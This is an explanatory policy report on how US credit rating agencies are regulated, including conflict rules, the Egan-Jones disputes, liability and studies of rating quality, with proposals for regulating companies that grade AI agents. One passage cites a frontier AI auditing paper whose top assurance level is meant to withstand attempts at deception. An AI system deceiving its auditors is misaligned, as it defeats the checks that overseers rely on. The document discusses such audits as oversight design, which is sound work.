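A 2009 addition to Rule 17g-5, the SEC's main rule on conflicts of interest, requires that the data an issuer gives to the agency rating its structured deal also be posted on a password-protected website. Other NRSROs can then use the data to publish unsolicited ratings.

Few unsolicited ratings have followed. An agency that nobody hired has to do nearly as much work as the hired one but earns no fee. An agency that looks at the data for ten or more securities in a year must rate at least a tenth of them. Since May 2010, the SEC has exempted deals sold only outside the United States, and it has repeatedly extended that exemption.

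Congress nearly went much further. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign an agency to each new structured security, so that the issuer could no longer choose the agency. The final Act replaced this with a study. The resulting report, dated December 2012 and listed in the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, mainly recommended holding a public discussion. That discussion took place in May 2013, but the SEC never proposed a system of its own.

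### The 10 percent rule

The SEC also limits how much an agency may depend on one client. Since 2007, it has barred agencies from issuing or maintaining a rating at the request of anyone who supplied 10 percent or more of the agency's net revenue in the last fiscal year. The SEC considered this a very high share and thought an agency would struggle to stay impartial toward such a client, so it banned the conflict instead of asking agencies to disclose and manage it.

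The rule hardly affects the largest agencies, but a new agency may have only a handful of clients. The SEC gave temporary exemptions to two small agencies in 2008 and later to their successors, KBRA and Morningstar. Those two were moving from selling ratings to subscribers to charging issuers, and they started with commercial mortgage securities, where a few banks arranged most of the deals. The SEC extended both exemptions twice to give them time to find other clients.

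Egan-Jones asked for similar treatment in late 2025. An insurance company wanted many additional ratings by the end of the year, which would have pushed the insurer's share of the agency's revenue past 10 percent. The SEC (2026) refused on March 23, 2026. Egan-Jones had been subject to the rule since 2007, and in 2022 it had settled a case in which the SEC found that it had willfully broken the rule, without admitting or denying the finding. The agency already had a varied business and had called the insurer's request unusual, so the SEC didn't think the rule would hold back its normal growth.

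The SEC was also concerned about secrecy. KBRA and Morningstar had published their mortgage ratings, often alongside ratings from other agencies. But usually only the client sees a private rating from Egan-Jones, so outsiders can't spot one that looks too generous.

Egan-Jones publicly criticized the refusal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026). It had argued in its application that an exemption would improve competition and transparency and protect investors. But the client was an insurer, so high ratings could lower the capital it had to hold.

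### Egan-Jones's other dispute with the SEC

Egan-Jones also wanted to rate asset-backed and government securities again. It had lost its registration for both in January 2013, after the SEC found that it had overstated its experience with them when it first applied. Risk.net's *Egan-Jones becomes first rating agency to be barred by SEC* notes that no agency had lost this registration before. The order allowed Egan-Jones to reapply after 18 months, but it waited until October 2025.

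The SEC (2026) opened proceedings on the new application the same day it refused the exemption. It had doubts about when Egan-Jones had begun rating these securities and about the statements from large investors that must support such an application. It also asked whether Egan-Jones had enough money and management to produce ratings with integrity, given what SEC examiners had found. The SEC rejected the application on August 12.

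Egan-Jones (2026) responded that it had applied at clients' request and expected to be able to address any concerns. Its registrations for financial institutions, insurers and corporate issuers were unaffected. It also pointed to its early warnings about Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers. Egan-Jones's chief executive, Sean Egan, says in Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026) that more than 10 percent of the firm's employees work on compliance and governance. He adds that when the two major older agencies change their ratings of larger public companies, they move toward Egan-Jones's rating about 85 percent of the time.

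That record is relevant, but it covers public companies that Egan-Jones rated without being asked. In 2025 the agency also rated more than 3,000 private credit deals with about 20 analysts, or roughly three deals per analyst each week. Outsiders can't easily compare those ratings with other agencies' ratings.

Egan-Jones has a stronger argument about competition. In March, it pointed out that Congress wants more competition among raters. Fitch, Moody's and S&P still had 94 percent of all outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, down from 99 percent in 2007. A regulator that turns away small agencies helps those three stay dominant. But the SEC had specific doubts about this applicant, and another agency won registration in January 2026.

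The SEC may also be looking into the agency's existing business. In November 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (2025) reported, citing unnamed people, that enforcement lawyers were examining whether executives had put improper commercial pressure on its ratings. An investigation doesn't establish that they did. Egan-Jones's investor-paid ratings once appeared to make S&P more careful, but its independence in that business doesn't guarantee independence when a client wants a private rating for its own investment.

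### Taking ratings out of federal rules

Section 939A of Dodd-Frank targeted the legal benefits that inflate demand for high ratings. It gave federal agencies a year to review every rule that relied on credit ratings and required them to replace the ratings with another standard of creditworthiness.

The replacements took much longer. Bank regulators removed ratings from their main capital rules in 2013. Many banks now calculate the capital they need for a tranche of a securitization with a formula based on the capital that the underlying loans would require, the share of those loans in serious trouble, and the tranche's place in the order of losses. The SEC didn't remove ratings from Regulation M, which restricts trading around new securities offerings, until June 2023. One exemption in the rule had required an investment-grade rating. For ordinary bonds, the exemption now requires an estimated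 chance of default below 0.055 percent over 12 months.

Unlike a letter grade, this test specifies an event, a period and a number, so a failed prediction would at least be visible. But Section 939A applied only to federal rules, so ratings could still be used in state insurance rules and private contracts.

### Lawsuits and a rule that backfired

Dodd-Frank also tried to make agencies liable for careless work. To sue for securities fraud, an investor must normally present facts that strongly suggest the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. Section 933 lets investors suing a rating agency instead present facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts its method relied on, or to verify them with an independent source.

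This is easier than showing that the agency didn't believe its own rating, but ordinary carelessness isn't enough. The investor also has to prove the other elements of the claim, including that the rating caused the loss. No well-known judgment against a rating agency has come from this provision.

The repeal of Rule 436(g) had a much more immediate effect. A company that sells bonds to the public files a registration statement with the SEC. Experts who agree to be named in it, such as accountants who certify the company's figures, can be liable for errors unless they show that they investigated reasonably. Rule 436(g) exempted NRSROs from this liability until Dodd-Frank repealed it, effective July 22, 2010.

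The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include their ratings. But SEC rules required issuers of many asset-backed securities to disclose the ratings in the same documents. These issuers couldn't comply without the agencies' consent, so public sales of new asset-backed securities stopped.

The SEC's staff backed down on the day the repeal took effect, telling Ford's lending company, which sells securities backed by car loans, that it wouldn't recommend action against issuers that left the ratings out. This exemption was supposed to last six months, but in November 2010 the staff extended it indefinitely. Investors still used ratings and issuers still paid for them, while the agencies avoided liability by keeping the ratings out of the official documents.

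### The settlements and the free-speech defence

The largest payments came from claims under older laws. In February 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P under a 1989 law passed after an earlier banking crisis, accusing it of defrauding investors in mortgage securities and CDOs. S&P settled two years later for $1.375 billion, shared among the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. Moody's reached a similar settlement in January 2017 for almost $864 million. Both signed statements describing how they had rated the securities, but neither admitted breaking the law.

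S&P tried to get the federal case dismissed by arguing that its promises of objective, independent ratings were too vague for investors to rely on. The judge rejected that argument in 2013. A rater of AI agents that advertises its independence should assume that a court may hold it to that claim.

Courts have sometimes accepted the agencies' claim to free-speech protection under the First Amendment. In 1999 a federal appeals court threw out a Colorado school district's suit against Moody's over an unfavorable article about the district's bonds. The district hadn't asked Moody's for a rating, and the article was publicly available.

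The defence is weaker for ratings that an agency prepares for a deal and shows to a few investors. For that reason, a federal judge in New York refused in 2009 to apply it to ratings of a complex investment fund. CalPERS, California's public employees' pension fund, sued over ratings of that investment fund and two similar ones. S&P settled for $125 million in 2015 and Moody's for $130 million in 2016.

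Congress declared in Dodd-Frank that rating agencies' work is "fundamentally commercial in character" and should be subject to the same standards of liability as auditing. That declaration may influence judges, but Congress can't override the First Amendment.

In Australia, where that obstacle didn't exist, local councils sued S&P after losing most of the money they had put into complex notes it had rated AAA. In 2014 an appeals court upheld a ruling that S&P had been negligent, partly because it had accepted a figure for how much the underlying market moved from the bank that created the notes, instead of calculating its own. The councils hadn't paid S&P, but the court held that it owed them reasonable care because it knew investors like them would rely on the rating.

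### Whether the ratings got better

The best-known test of the reforms found little benefit. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act passed in July 2010. Afterwards, the agencies gave lower ratings to companies with similar finances and issued more false warnings, meaning speculative grades for companies that didn't default within a year. Bond and share prices also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that the downgrades contained less new information.

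The researchers argue that the agencies were protecting themselves. An agency faces lawsuits and hearings if it rates a failing company too high, but hardly any penalty if it rates a sound one too low. It can reduce its own risk by lowering ratings across the board, without learning anything new about the companies. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share. The researchers argue that Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect in those industries.

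The rise in false warnings shows only that the agencies became stricter. Fewer than 1 in 100 BB-rated companies default in an average year, so nearly all BB ratings count as false warnings even if the agency is perfectly accurate. The weaker price reactions are better evidence that the quality of ratings declined.

The study also came too early to test most of the reforms, because its data end in 2012, before the SEC adopted its main rules on sales, disclosure and internal controls. The main changes by then were in the threat of lawsuits and the political mood. The recession had also ended, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison difficult even with controls for the economy.

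DeHaan (2017), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, reached a more favorable conclusion: corporate ratings performed better after the crisis than before it, although investors relied on them less. This result and the finding about price reactions can both be true, because investors who have stopped trusting an agency may ignore even an accurate downgrade. The improvement doesn't prove that Dodd-Frank helped, since agencies embarrassed by the crisis might have improved without it.

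In structured finance, issuers still chose the rater, and supervision hadn't removed the temptation to win clients back with higher ratings. S&P lost much of its business in commercial mortgage securities after it withdrew ratings from a deal at the last moment in 2011. Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, found that it then rated such securities more generously than its competitors did.

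### What binds a rater of AI agents now

None of these rules applies to trust scores. The SEC's rules cover opinions on whether a borrower will repay, and even a credit rating agency can avoid them if it doesn't want NRSRO status. A company can grade AI agents without a license, an examination or a limit on what one developer pays it.

General consumer law still applies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a US company that deceives its customers. In 2014 TRUSTe, which sold trust marks to websites, agreed to pay $200,000 over FTC charges that it had promised to recheck certified sites every year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times. The FTC didn't have to decide whether the sites deserved their trust marks. A rater that claims to retest every agent after an update, but doesn't, could face a similar case.

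Buyers can also sue under a contract or, in some circumstances, for negligent misrepresentation. But many will have read a free grade on a website whose terms disclaim all responsibility.

Some rules may apply to particular raters. The verifiers that Connecticut approves under its pilot program will have to meet the state's conditions. The European Union's AI Act sets standards of independence and competence for "notified bodies", which check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale, but a company doesn't need to be a notified body to publish a trust score. The EU does supervise some raters outside credit, however, and since July 2026 has required companies that rate businesses on environmental and social issues to obtain authorization.

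Professional standards are developing faster than law. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for organizations that audit how companies manage AI. These audits cover a company's procedures, not how often an agent fails. In September 2025, the UK government announced plans for a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI. Neither the standard nor the UK plans would show whether agents that a rater grades A behave better than those it grades B.

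*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), a paper led by AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, sets a higher standard for auditors of the largest developers. It recommends giving auditors secure access to information that developers don't publish, and it defines four levels of assurance, from a short audit of a system to continuous checks that could withstand attempts at deception. A small rater probably couldn't afford the upper levels, but any rater could state its level of assurance, so that buyers can distinguish a test through a public website from one with access to the developer's logs.

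### Which reforms to copy, and what they would cost

Published rating histories should come first, because they take little work and let outsiders test everything else. A rater would post one free file listing every grade, its date, the agent's exact configuration and the reason for any change or withdrawal. This might take a few hours a month if the rater keeps orderly records. The file shouldn't have the one-year delay that credit agencies get, since an agent may change several times in a year.

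A limit on each client's share of revenue is more expensive for a newcomer. To keep every client below 10 percent, a rater needs at least 11 clients. A rater that earns $500,000 a year and charges $12,000 per grade can sell only four grades a year to any one developer. A large developer with 20 agents would have to go to a bigger rater, which would make it harder for new raters to grow.

A better version would require a rater to disclose, from its first day, any client that provides more than 10 percent of its revenue, and would ban such clients only after a few years. The SEC allowed KBRA at least four years. The limit should count everything the developer buys, including consulting. Otherwise a developer could stay under it by paying $10,000 for the grade and another $200,000 labeled as security advice. The limit should also treat companies under the same owner as one client.

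Examinations would take staff time. PolicyRisk's *SEC Wants More Paperwork From Credit Raters* (2026) estimates that complying with the SEC's main record-keeping rule takes 11 agencies a total of about 3,883 hours a year. That averages 353 hours each, or roughly a fifth of a full-time job, although a small agency presumably needs less time than S&P. A rater with five employees could manage that, but not a dozen rules that each took as much time.

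Examiners of agent raters should also check the grades themselves, which the SEC can't do with credit ratings. A full retest costs $12,000, so for a rater that sells 50 grades a year at that price, retesting two of them would cost 4 percent of its revenue. The examiner should choose the two without warning and publish the results under the rater's name.

The people who examine raters also need oversight. GAO's *Updating Assessments of Staff Procedures Could Improve Key Agency Operations* (2026) explains that Dodd-Frank requires the SEC to assess its own controls over examination staff every year. A private accreditor of agent raters would need a similar check, especially if the raters pay its fees.

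Raters' liability needs the most care. Suppose a rater sells 100 grades a year at $15,000 each, and two of the graded agents each cause $1 million in damage. If the rater had to cover both losses in full, it would owe $2 million but have only $1.5 million in revenue. Small raters would close, refuse to grade agents that handle money, or give everyone a C to be safe. Developers of good agents would then have little reason to seek a grade.

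The law could instead hold a rater liable for careless work, not for every wrong prediction. The rater would owe damages if it skipped tests it said it had run, graded the wrong configuration or ignored a failure in its own logs. A cap of ten times the fee would limit the rater's damages in the example to $300,000, even if it had been careless both times, and an insurer could plausibly cover that. The cap should not apply to a grade the rater knew was false. The rater also shouldn't be allowed to disclaim liability in its terms of use while advertising the grade to buyers, or it could avoid liability as easily as the credit agencies did in 2010.
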